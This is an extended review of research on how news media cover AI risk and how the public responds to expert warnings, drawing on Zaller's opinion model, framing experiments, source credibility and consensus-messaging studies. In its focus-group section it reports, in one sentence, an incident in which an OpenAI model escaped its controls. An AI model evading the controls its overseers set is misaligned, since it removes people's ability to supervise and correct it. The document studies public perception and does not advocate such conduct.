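Content analysis can test such impressions. Researchers collect a large set of articles and classify each one by fixed rules, now often with a language model's help. Lüders and colleagues examined 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. They counted 1,247 appearances by people who commented on the technology. Company representatives and scientists each accounted for 30% of these appearances. When the team counted scientists with apparent ties to technology companies as part of the company group, that group's share rose to 34% and the scientists' share fell to 26%.

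Most speakers appeared only once, but Elon Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman 32. Of the speakers with relevant expertise, 41% built AI systems, 25% assessed the technology's consequences, and only 20% studied how it works. German readers would therefore have had fewer people to turn to for an independent judgment of what the technology could do.

Company voices were more dominant in the United States. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67% of the people *The New York Times* quoted in its AI coverage from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Reporters tended to treat these insiders as the authorities on what a system could do and to present experts from universities and civil society as sceptics or contrarians. The sample covers one newspaper over three months, and Barakat belongs to a firm that is critical of the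 industry's power, but a Reuters Institute study of six British news outlets found a similar pattern before ChatGPT was released. A third of the AI articles in that study drew on industry sources, nearly twice as many as drew on academics.

A few company heads receive most of the media coverage of AI leaders. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) describes a report for which the media-measurement firm Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025. Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk had 27%, and Dario Amodei, whose company stresses safety, had 4%. These are shares of the coverage of leaders, so they do not show how much academics got.

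Expert warnings may change whom newspapers quote for a while. Early in the German coverage, newspapers mostly quoted people who used chatbots or were affected by them but had no special knowledge of them. In April 2023, just after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, newspapers quoted developers and specialists in the technology's consequences more often than these laypeople. Lüders and colleagues think the letter may have contributed to this shift, but they saw no lasting effect.

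None of these studies settles whether journalists favour alarming experts. Researchers would have to compare the views of the experts in the news with those of the whole field to find out. Barakat's finding suggests that newspapers stage a conflict between insiders and outsiders, which readers could mistake for the balance of expert opinion.

### Which risks get space

Catastrophic AI risks take up less of the news than critics feared in 2023. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could cover several kinds of risk.

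| Kind of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job loss, election manipulation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images, encouragement of violence |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

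About one article in fourteen mentioned an existential risk, while a quarter mentioned economic harm. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the risks into categories, and its choices often differed from those of the human coders. The team also had to leave out most of the articles it had identified, many of which were behind paywalls.

In a companion study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham and colleagues found that about a fifth of American articles on AI's harms dealt with the safety and failures of AI systems. In these articles, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction or loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about malfunctions, such as chatbot safeguards that users could easily break. Two readers could therefore both learn from the news that AI is unsafe but fear different dangers.

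North American readers get a gloomier picture of AI than readers in some other places, mostly because their news is gloomier in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024, using language models to identify each story's lesson and whether its tone was negative. North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson than those elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5 points after adjusting for the North American articles' more negative tone. The North American newspapers were less negative about AI than about other subjects, with about 33% of their AI articles negative, compared with 41% of their other articles.

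*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that their coverage of AI was cautious in tone and focused more on current effects than on speculative futures. Together, the content analyses suggest that readers of mainstream news occasionally see extinction mentioned but read far more often about jobs, deception and discrimination.

### What people searched for

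One way to study what the audience took up from media coverage is to look at what people search for online. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement, the pause letter and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine. Searches about those cases and about regulation then rose sharply.

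Trippenbach and colleagues explain the contrast through psychology. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. A parent can picture losing a child more easily than the end of humanity. The framework of Kasperson and colleagues supports this explanation, since a death linked to an unfamiliar technology has high signal value. This would also explain why experts' statements could dominate the Twitter record up to 2018 but mattered less in 2025, since few vivid cases of harm competed with them in the earlier period.

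The researchers work for campaign and advocacy organisations, and they wanted to know which messages would mobilise people. In their test of campaign messages, extinction also did worst. Their interest does not make the search figures wrong, but the explanation relies on those figures more than it should.

Search-trend services such as Google Trends usually show searches relative to the highest point on the chart, not as a count. A large peak in 2025 therefore flattens everything before it, and "near zero" may still stand for many thousands of searches. The chart may also miss people alarmed by the 2023 statement who searched for other terms, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" or "will AI kill us". Someone who had read the whole warning in a headline had little left to look up, whereas the suicide stories had a named victim, a lawsuit and new details to follow.

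The comparison also lacks a control group. Many more people used chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, so any story about them would have reached a more interested audience. Other AI news may have added to the searches for "AI regulation", since European Union rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply that August.

Search data are a reasonable measure of curiosity, and so of salience, but a poor measure of concern. The same paper cites polls in which about 60% of people consistently said they were concerned about losing control of AI, while hardly anyone was searching for "AI extinction". The timing also makes the data lopsided, because when the paper appeared in November 2025, searches about the extinction statement had had more than two years to fade, while searches about the suicide stories had had less than three months.

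## When people adopt an expert's view and when they resist it

Someone who reads that AI could end humanity may believe the claim, reject it or forget it by the following week, and neither news coverage nor search data can show which. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, presents one of the most influential theories of how people respond to political messages. Zaller developed it from American opinion on subjects such as foreign wars, presidents and race, so applying it to AI goes beyond his evidence. The theory still gives definite predictions about who should change their minds after an expert warning.

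### From a message to an answer

Political scientists call the theory the receive-accept-sample model, or RAS. Its basic unit is the *consideration*, which Zaller defines as any reason that might lead a person to take one side of an issue or the other. "Turing Award winners are worried" is a consideration about AI, and so is "the chatbot couldn't do my tax return".

A person *receives* a message when they encounter and understand it. People with high *political awareness*, meaning they follow and understand public affairs, are more likely to do so. Zaller measured awareness mostly with factual questions.

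People then *accept* the message or reject it. They tend to resist messages that clash with their values and loyalties, which Zaller calls *predispositions*, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Suppose two people who dislike government regulation read a warning from the head of an AI company. One knows that the company is asking for new licensing rules and discounts the warning. The other has never heard of the proposal and accepts it.

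Messages that people accept become considerations in their memory. When a pollster asks a question, people sample from these considerations and average the ones that come to mind, rather than report an opinion they have already formed. Recent considerations come to mind most easily. Zaller and Feldman (1992) added that the questionnaire itself makes some ideas more accessible, which is one reason to expect different answers from a survey that names extinction and one that asks an open question.

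In Zaller's account, most people have no fixed attitude for a warning to overturn. He describes attitude change as a shift in the balance of considerations in a person's mind, which permanently alters how likely they are to give each answer. Suppose someone holds ten considerations about AI, three of them alarming. If one comes to mind at random each time they are surveyed, they will sound worried 30% of the time. If they then accept five more alarming considerations, eight of their fifteen will be alarming, and they will sound worried 53% of the time.

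### Who moves after a single warning

The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the product of two chances:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance, given reception)

Awareness raises the first factor. Its influence on the second depends on the person's values. A simplified way to write the second factor is

P(acceptance, given reception) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c·A·V))

where A is awareness, V is positive if the message fits the person's values and negative if it clashes with them, and b and c are numbers that researchers estimate from surveys, with c above zero. For someone with no awareness at all, A is zero and values make no difference. As awareness grows, people become more likely to accept messages that suit them and less likely to accept the rest.

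The following figures are illustrative. They describe three people whose values all clash with an expert's warning.

| Awareness | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting, if received | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Moderately aware people are the most likely to change their views. They are three times as likely as the least aware people to receive the warning and only slightly less likely to accept it. The most aware people are almost certain to receive it, but they usually reject it because they know enough to see what is wrong with it from their own point of view. People who never hear a warning and people who are well prepared to resist it can therefore look the same in a poll, since neither group's views change much.

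The peak in the middle depends on how intense the message is. Zaller treats the intensity of a message and the familiarity of the issue as the two features that most alter the pattern. If a warning were so intense that all three people had a 0.95 chance of receiving it, their chances of changing their minds would be 0.57, 0.48 and 0.19, with the least aware person the most likely to change. Values also matter: if the warning fit the most aware person's values, so that they had a 0.9 chance of accepting it, their chance of changing would be 0.86, the highest of the three.

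### When two camps of experts disagree

In 2023 the public heard from some experts who thought extinction was a serious danger and others who thought it was a distraction. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to cases like this, where people are exposed to opposing messages and one or both may affect them.

In the same illustration, suppose a warning and a reassurance are equally loud. The table shows three people whose values fit the warning, perhaps because they distrust new technology.

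| Awareness | Chance of taking in the warning | Chance of taking in the reassurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| High | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

The numbers are reversed for people whose values fit the reassurance. The most aware people in the two groups therefore move far apart, while the least aware pick up a little of each message and lean neither way. The average in a poll of everyone could stay the same even though the attentive public had split.

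Zaller's main historical example is the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals became more supportive of the war, because the pro-war message was stronger and was the only one most of them received. Highly informed liberals turned against it, because they had picked up a newer, less prominent antiwar message. If people had simply reasoned their way to an opinion, the two groups would have had no obvious reason to move in opposite directions.

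The model has done less well elsewhere. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on the 1988 Canadian election, in which the main issue was a proposed free-trade agreement with the United States. The governing Conservatives supported the agreement, the two main opposition parties opposed it, and news coverage was balanced. The election study interviewed 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days. Reception was much as the model predicts. Among the most aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on relations with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third.

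Among voters who had received the messages, awareness did not strengthen the link between predispositions and opinions. As the campaign went on, the likelihood that voters predisposed against the agreement would support it fell by an estimated 66 percentage points among the least aware and 55 among the most aware, whereas the model predicts a larger drop among the most aware. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a hard-fought campaign, even inattentive voters can connect a message to their values once they have received it.

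A defender of the model could reply that awareness should matter less when a message is very loud. Dobrzynska and Blais expected this reply and considered it a weakness of the theory, because intensity and familiarity are loosely defined and an analyst can choose values for them after seeing the results. With AI, an analyst could likewise call the extinction warning "loud" to explain a shift among inattentive people, or "quiet" to explain why there wasn't one. A fair test would measure how many people had received the warning before looking at whose opinions changed.

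### What Zaller withdrew and what he kept

Twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012) replied to his critics in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*. He defended the core model but gave up several claims around it, including the one most relevant to experts. The book had contained a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, where science-minded experts debate policy in the open and their conclusions spread to the public through leaders whom people trust. He now thinks that interest groups, activists and ambitious politicians, rather than scientists, start most new partisan policies, though opinion may still flow from the top down. On abortion, for instance, the people who mattered were feminists and religious leaders, and even the hospital physicians who had raised the issue in the 1950s were acting on Catholic doctrine.

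If that is right, researchers who warn about AI may have less influence on public opinion than the campaigners, companies and politicians who take up their warnings. An experiment that shows people only a scientific statement may therefore not capture how warnings affect opinion outside a survey.

Another objection is that the model makes people look too passive. The political scientist Cindy Kam argued that citizens can think actively about a message and argue against it. Zaller accepts that they can but doubts that they often do in politics. His evidence is that well-informed people's opinions follow party lines even when the opinions have no obvious logical connection. Among the best-informed quarter of American voters in 2008, 84% of those who opposed government health care also wanted to allow handguns, compared with 45% of those who favoured it. A view on health insurance doesn't imply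 a view on handguns, so he concludes that these voters took both opinions from the same leaders. He grants that a single survey like this could have other explanations, and he relies on changes over time, as in the Vietnam case, to rule them out.

On some issues, people clearly do resist. Political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that Americans' views on abortion were almost as stable as their party loyalties over 15 years. The correlation between 1982 and 1997 was 0.59 for abortion views and 0.63 for party loyalty. When the parties took opposing sides on abortion, some voters changed parties to match their opinions. Voters who care intensely about a single issue form an *issue public*, and the model underestimates them.

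Zaller also concedes that studies of real events probably overstate the power of leaders. Politicians tend to take positions they expect voters to accept and keep quiet about the others. He cites President Kennedy, who privately thought the United States could not succeed in Vietnam but believed voters would punish him for losing it. Researchers observe only the messages that leaders chose to send, which are the ones voters were more likely to accept. Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the message.

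Opinions that people take from leaders or experts may have little effect on what they do. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters adopt their party's position on an issue but give it little weight when choosing a candidate. Someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity may likewise be repeating what respectable people say.

### Facts, cues and frames

Zaller's word "message" covers several kinds of persuasion that affect people in different ways. Suppose that someone is deciding whether to support a pause in training advanced AI, and has two considerations. Slowing down might prevent a disaster, which counts +4 in favour, and it might delay new medicines, which counts −2. If the person gives each a weight of one half, their overall support is

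½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = +1

*New information* changes what the person believes. If they learn that a pause would hardly delay medicines, their −2 for medicines becomes 0 and support rises to +2. A *frame* changes how much weight each belief gets, but not the beliefs themselves. After reading an article that focuses on human survival, the person might give the danger a weight of three-quarters and medicines one-quarter, which raises support to +2.5. A *cue* lets the person form an opinion without weighing these beliefs. If they hear that a scientist they admire supports a pause, they support it too.

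Real warnings combine the three. The 2023 extinction statement was mostly a frame and a set of cues, so researchers who show people the whole statement can't tell which part had an effect. The effect of the cues depends partly on whether people find the source credible.

### Competing frames and fading effects

Most early framing experiments showed each participant a single frame, but in public debate people usually hear both sides. Dennis Chong and James Druckman therefore tested competing frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They ran two experiments with adults and college students, one about limiting urban growth and the other about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. They first tested which arguments people found persuasive. Protecting open space was a strong argument for limiting growth, building a sense of community was a weak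 one, and the economic cost was a strong argument against limits. They then randomly assigned participants to read different combinations of arguments, some one-sided and some two-sided, with some arguments repeated.

A frame's strength mattered more than how often people read it. Strong frames moved opinion, while weak ones had little effect even when repeated. When people read two opposing strong frames, their opinions fell between the two, closer to where they would have been with no frame. A weak frame set against a strong one could backfire and push some readers towards the other side. Competition between frames therefore reduced the effects of framing but did not remove them.

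Applied to AI, these results suggest that the critics of 2023 could blunt the extinction warning only if readers found "look at the harms happening now" at least as compelling as "this could kill everyone". Arguing more loudly would not be enough. Unlike with the arguments about urban growth, though, a reader can accept both of these messages.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman studied how people respond to opposing messages that arrive at different times. One of their two experiments concerned the Patriot Act, the American antiterrorism law of 2001. Messages that people read together cancelled each other out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found that the effects of framing on opinions about campaign finance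 had disappeared ten days after people saw it.

Fading follows from Zaller's account, since recent considerations come to mind more easily than older ones. But Chong and Druckman found that people who deliberately evaluated the information as they read it kept more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message. This fits a rival theory that the political scientists Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995) defend in *The Responsive Voter*. They argue that people keep a running impression, update it whenever they learn something, and may then forget the reasons. So a person could remain uneasy about AI for years after forgetting which scientist had caused the unease.

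If people rebuild their opinions from memory each time, as one theory holds, experts must keep repeating a warning, and whoever spoke last has the advantage. If people keep a running impression, as the other theory holds, one memorable warning can have a lasting effect. Experiments that measure opinion minutes after people read a text cannot distinguish between the two theories, and they measure the effect of warnings when it is strongest.

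### When AI experts should carry the public with them

This work implies that people are most likely to adopt an expert's view when experts send a united message, the issue is unfamiliar, and people have weak prior views about it. When experts agree, people hear no opposing message that they might accept instead. On an unfamiliar issue, people have few other considerations to weigh against the new one and little idea of how it relates to their values. Weak prior views also give them less reason to object. The same work implies that people are likely to resist when experts openly contradict one another, when everyone already has experience of the subject, or when the message conflicts with a firm conviction.

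In spring 2023 AI met some of these conditions. Few people had used the new chatbots. The Pew Research Center found that March that 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. Most voters did not yet know their party's position on AI. People who saw only headlines about hundreds of famous signers had less reason to doubt the warning than people who also read the criticism, because experts seemed more united to them. The danger was less novel, since films and earlier warnings had linked AI with human extinction for years. The warning may therefore have reminded many people of an old idea and made it more respectable.

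By late 2026 most people in rich countries had used AI, which should make opinion harder to change. If someone has three considerations about AI, none of them alarming, and accepts one alarming claim, then one in four of their considerations is alarming. If they had started with thirty, it would be one in thirty-one. A person who uses a chatbot every day at work is more like the second case.

Using AI teaches people more about some of its risks than others, though. Users can see that a chatbot invents facts, and some have seen it take over part of their job. Ordinary use doesn't show them whether a far more capable system would escape human control. Because people still depend on others to learn about that risk, experts should find it easier to change their minds about loss of control than about misinformation. But experts also disagree most about loss of control. They agree more about disinformation,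 which researchers and the British public both put among their chief worries, but many people are already worried about it, so warnings have less scope to raise their concern.

People's prior views also make them more receptive to some experts than to others. The public is less optimistic about AI than experts are, so a warning fits what many people already feel, while reassurance contradicts it. The model therefore predicts that attentive people will accept alarming statements more readily than comforting ones, even from equally qualified speakers. But this worry is largely about AI in general, so people would not necessarily accept a claim about extinction as easily as one about scams. Party loyalties may divide people who share this worry, as they have on other issues.

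Even accurate polls today may not predict how people will respond after an AI disaster. In 1988 only 18% of Americans favoured sending troops to defend Saudi Arabia if Iran attacked it. Less than two years later, after Iraq invaded neighbouring Kuwait, more than 75% favoured sending troops to defend Saudi Arabia. Zaller uses the case to show that people answering a survey cannot foresee what they will think in a crisis. He borrows the political scientist V. O. Key's term *latent opinion* for views that polls may miss but that emerge later, when events and political competition give people a reason to act on them. An expert warning that seems to have had no effect in a survey might still shape how people interpret a serious accident, because they will already have heard what such an accident would mean.

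## Which experts are believed about AI

When people hear a warning about AI, they judge the speaker as well as the argument. The political scientist James Druckman examined how much the speaker matters in two laboratory experiments, reported in *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001). In one, participants read a statement about government aid to the poor that stressed either helping people in need or the cost to the government. Druckman attributed the statement to either Colin Powell, a widely admired retired general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. In the other, participants read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that stressed either free speech or public safety. Druckman attributed it to either *The New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a gossip tabloid.

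The frames changed opinion when they came from Powell or the *Times*, but the same words from Springer or the *Enquirer* had no reliable effect. People apparently change how much weight they give a consideration only when certain speakers raise it.

Druckman chose sources that differed greatly in credibility. Few people who warn about AI are as widely respected as Powell was or as easy to dismiss as Springer. The experiments are good evidence that a complete lack of credibility can keep a frame from having an effect, but they give little indication of how much influence a partly trusted speaker loses.

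An expert's credibility also depends on the audience. In *Who said what?*, the political scientists Todd Hartman and Christopher Weber report two survey experiments in which frames worked only when the source and the reader shared an ideology. This was true for both liberals and conservatives, regardless of the frame's content. The same scientist may therefore be credible to one reader but not to another, even if both know the scientist's qualifications.

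### Knowledge and trustworthiness

Druckman took his definition of credibility from the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins. An audience finds a speaker credible if it believes that the speaker knows which considerations matter to a decision and will honestly reveal what they know. Both beliefs are necessary, so an audience has no reason to follow a speaker it considers honest but uninformed, or well-informed but dishonest. Because credibility depends on what the audience believes, people may find a fraud more credible than a real expert.

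The head of an AI company who warns about AI is hard to rate on either measure. Executives see test results and unreleased models that outsiders don't, and some, such as Dario Amodei, trained as researchers. But knowing a product well doesn't make someone an expert on labour markets or elections, and nobody has experience of the events an extinction warning describes. People might reasonably believe a chief executive's account of what a model did in testing but doubt their forecast for humanity.

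The speaker's motives are also unclear. People tend to believe admissions that go against the speaker's interests, and a warning about one's own product looks like such an admission. If the head of a car company announced that its cars might explode, most drivers would assume the danger was real. But a warning about AI can also benefit the speaker. It implies that the product is very powerful, which may attract investors, and it may lead to regulations that increase the speaker's own power, as Lazar and colleagues feared in 2023. Executives who keep building the technology also give people a reason to wonder whether they believe their own warnings. They usually reply that less careful rivals would build it anyway, but people will accept that reply only if they trust the speaker.

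Employees who resign avoid part of this problem. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a researcher who quit Anthropic that September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". The researcher had inside knowledge and gave up a job, which gives the resignation what Kasperson and colleagues call high signal value. A former employee can still be wrong or have a grievance.

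### What Americans thought of the messengers in September 2026

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 45% of adults had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some, and 3% had a lot.

Landymore reports that in a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults in the same month, 26% thought AI leaders' warnings of threats to human existence were a marketing stunt, while about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

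The two polls are compatible, because someone can distrust a person and still think a particular statement of theirs is sincere. If both polls describe the same population, at least 48% of Americans (74 minus 26) have little or no trust in AI company leaders but do not call their warnings a stunt. Some of them may think the leaders are reckless but sincerely afraid, and others may have no view of the leaders' motives.

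Neither poll can show whether AI leaders' words persuaded anyone, because neither had a comparison group. Landymore's conclusion that the public is by and large "buying what AI leaders are saying" is therefore somewhat stronger than the figures support. People may share a company head's fear because they learned it from films, journalists, academics or their own use of AI, and many may have feared AI before any executive spoke.

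Academic researchers also start at a disadvantage as messengers. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) finds that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Political ideology and media habits predicted views of climate science much better than views of AI.

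People who think AI science has unintended consequences already agree with part of a warning. They may doubt that AI scientists act prudently and still believe a scientist who admits this. The weak influence of ideology also suggests that, at least when the study appeared, liberals and conservatives would respond similarly to an AI scientist, which was not true of a climate scientist. However, the phrase "AI scientists" is ambiguous, because a respondent might think of a university professor or an OpenAI employee.

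### Company heads compared with a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the firm tested company heads' warnings on liberals and conservatives in two rounds of focus groups, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. There were groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message, so researchers can see which lines work.

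The script described current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, and then catastrophic risks. In July, the reason it gave for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with a plain account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its controls. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and concluded that the story needed a real example to work with both men and women, liberal and conservative.

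This fits the idea of credibility described above. Listeners who distrust executives can discount a warning that rests on executives' authority, but an account of an event gives them a fact to interpret. Participants still had to believe the narrator, and the account came in a script written to persuade them. The result is also a little at odds with *Who said what?*, because Musk had backed Donald Trump in 2024 and might have been expected to carry weight with conservatives. Because the passage named three people together, nobody can tell whether Musk made it more persuasive while the other two made it less so.

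The tests have several limitations. Engagious does not report group sizes, but focus groups are usually small, and people who agree to spend an evening discussing AI are not representative of the public. The firm did not randomly assign people to hear about the executives or the incident, so the July and August groups may have differed from the start. News about AI between the rounds could also have changed attitudes. The August script differed in other ways too. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have contributed to the better reception.

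Engagious was also looking for a message that would build support for safety rules. It names no sponsor, but it presents its main result as a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". It also tested an opposing script that promised longer lives, more food and a stronger economy, and participants did not believe many of the claims. Engagious itself described that script's arguments as weak, so the comparison was uneven. The scepticism is still consistent with the expectation that a worried public will accept alarming claims more readily than comforting ones.

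Participants also judged claims by their own experience. The July claim that AI makes people dumber failed because participants who used AI did not think it was making them dumber, although they worried about its effects on children. An expert's reputation would probably have helped little, since listeners thought they already knew the answer.

The July groups supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for crises. The credibility of the executives' extinction warnings may not have mattered much to people who wanted rules only to prevent job losses or protect children.

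### Six sources in one experiment

A fairer test would show people the same warning from different sources, assigned at random. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes such an experiment from April 2026, with 635 Chinese adults from an online panel. Each person saw one of twelve versions, chosen at random, of a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. The post described either a visible or an invisible AI risk and was attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers.

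The page kept every participant on the post for 40 seconds, so the experiment separates acceptance from reception, the two steps in Zaller's model. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after the post, so researchers can check whether a warning affects trust in the people who give it.

The source of a warning should matter more for risks people can't see directly, since someone can see a robot hit a pedestrian but must rely on others to learn that a hiring system is biased. Zhang's June 2026 data release contains raw answers and a codebook but no findings, so it does not yet show whether this is true or which source people believed most.

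About 106 people read each source, which limits how small a difference the experiment could detect. If the standard formula for comparing two groups applies, the 95% interval around the difference between two sources would extend about 0.27 standard deviations in each direction. The interval for how much larger that difference is for invisible risks would be twice as wide. The experiment could therefore show that people believe scientists far more than companies, but it could easily miss a moderate advantage. The participants also lived in a country where the government controls the media, so the results for official and media sources might not hold elsewhere.

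### From "experts agree" to "I agree"

If people suspect individual experts of ulterior motives, a communicator can instead use a *consensus message*, which tells people what share of experts agree on something. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming.

*The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) describes how such a message might work. In this model, the message first changes people's estimate of how many scientists agree. This estimate, the "gateway", then affects their own beliefs and how much they worry, which in turn affect their support for public action. The explanation relies on two mental shortcuts, assuming that a view most people share is probably right and that experts can be trusted.

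van der Linden and colleagues tested the model on 6,301 Americans, using quotas so that the sample resembled the population in age, education, political ideology and other traits. To hide the purpose of the study, they mixed questions about global warming with questions about the Apple Watch and drunk-driving laws. They then showed a random half of the participants the 97% statement while the others sorted words. Finally, they asked everyone the global warming questions again. The table shows how much the average answer changed in each group.

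| Outcome | Read the message | Sorted words | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of climate scientists who agree (0–100%) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 0.88 |
| Belief that global warming is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| Belief that humans cause it (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for more action (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

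People readily changed their estimate of what scientists think, but their own views moved much less. The message raised support for action by about 0.08 points more than a word-sorting task did, equivalent to one reader in twelve moving up one point on the seven-point scale. Worry rose by 0.18 points even among people who never saw the message, presumably because answering questions about global warming made them think about it. The message added only another 0.10 points.

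The model accounts for the small final effect by multiplying the links in the chain. Reading the message had a standardised link of 0.40 with perceived agreement, and perceived agreement had a link of 0.10 with support for action when all the routes between them are combined. A link of 0.10 means that a rise of one standard deviation in one goes with a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in the other. The predicted effect on support is therefore

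0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04

which matches the small difference in the table once the scales are made comparable. Among the beliefs in the chain, worry had the strongest link with support for action, at 0.20, compared with 0.03 for believing that warming is happening and 0.04 for believing that humans cause it.

Random assignment proves that the message changed the answers, but not that each link caused the next, because the changes in people's estimates of scientific agreement were not randomly assigned. People who raised their estimate most may have been more open to any news about climate change, in which case they would have become more worried anyway. Van der Linden and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring everyone twice, but they can't remove it.

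Besides the gateway, a consensus message may change beliefs by building some of the trust in scientists that it relies on. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) reports a nationally representative experiment with 2,545 Americans. People who learned of the scientific consensus on climate change also came to see climate scientists as more credible, especially as more skilled. This accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change.

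### Whose experts?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, is the best-known critic of consensus messages. Van der Linden and colleagues report that, among other objections, he questioned whether the model's chain of small steps mattered in practice for the final outcome, support for public action. Two other teams found that consensus messages did not directly change support for climate policy. The model's defenders reply that the effect is small and mostly indirect, so earlier studies may have had too few participants to detect it. The 2019 experiment was large enough and found a direct effect, but that effect was 0.09 standard deviations, measured minutes after reading, which doesn't answer Kahan's objection.

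Kahan's other objection is about what "expert" means. With Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, he ran the experiment in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011) with about 1,500 American adults. Participants read about a fictional scientist with impressive qualifications who had written a book on climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. The qualifications stayed the same, but the researchers randomly varied whether the scientist thought the risk was high or low. They then asked participants whether the scientist was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

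Readers were more likely to recognise the climate scientist as an expert when the scientist's position suited their values. People who favoured equality and collective responsibility were more likely to do so when the scientist warned of high risk, and people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom were more likely to do so when the scientist thought the risk was low. Kahan calls this tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group *cultural cognition*. It can make each side sincerely think that most experts agree with it, because each side counts only some scientists as experts.

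Kahan and colleagues predicted that news of a scientific consensus would push liberals and conservatives further apart, but that did not happen in the 2019 experiment. Conservatives raised their estimate of scientific agreement more than liberals did. They had more room to do so, since their average estimate began at 62% and the liberals' at 76%. Van der Linden and colleagues add that people find it less threatening to revise what they think scientists believe than to revise their own worldview. Yet conservatives' own beliefs and worry did not reliably change more than liberals' did, so much of the extra change in their estimates did not carry over to their own views.

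Both findings could hold because the studies put people in different situations. Readers of the 97% message get a finished count of experts and have no say in who is included. In everyday life, people encounter experts one at a time, in an article or a video, and can dismiss each one before they see any count. The public mostly encounters AI experts in this second way. So far, political ideology only weakly predicts what Americans think of AI scientists, so cultural cognition is less likely to shape which experts they believe than it is on climate change. That could change if one side came to see warnings about AI as an argument for government control.

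### Consensus messages about AI

Researchers have begun to apply the gateway belief model to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agreed. Those higher estimates led to more favourable beliefs and more hope about socially good AI, which in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to tell others about the subject.

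The message worked more through hope when people saw scientists as more able to work together effectively, and more through beliefs when people saw them as less able. A warning might work differently because it is meant to raise worry, which may not behave like hope.

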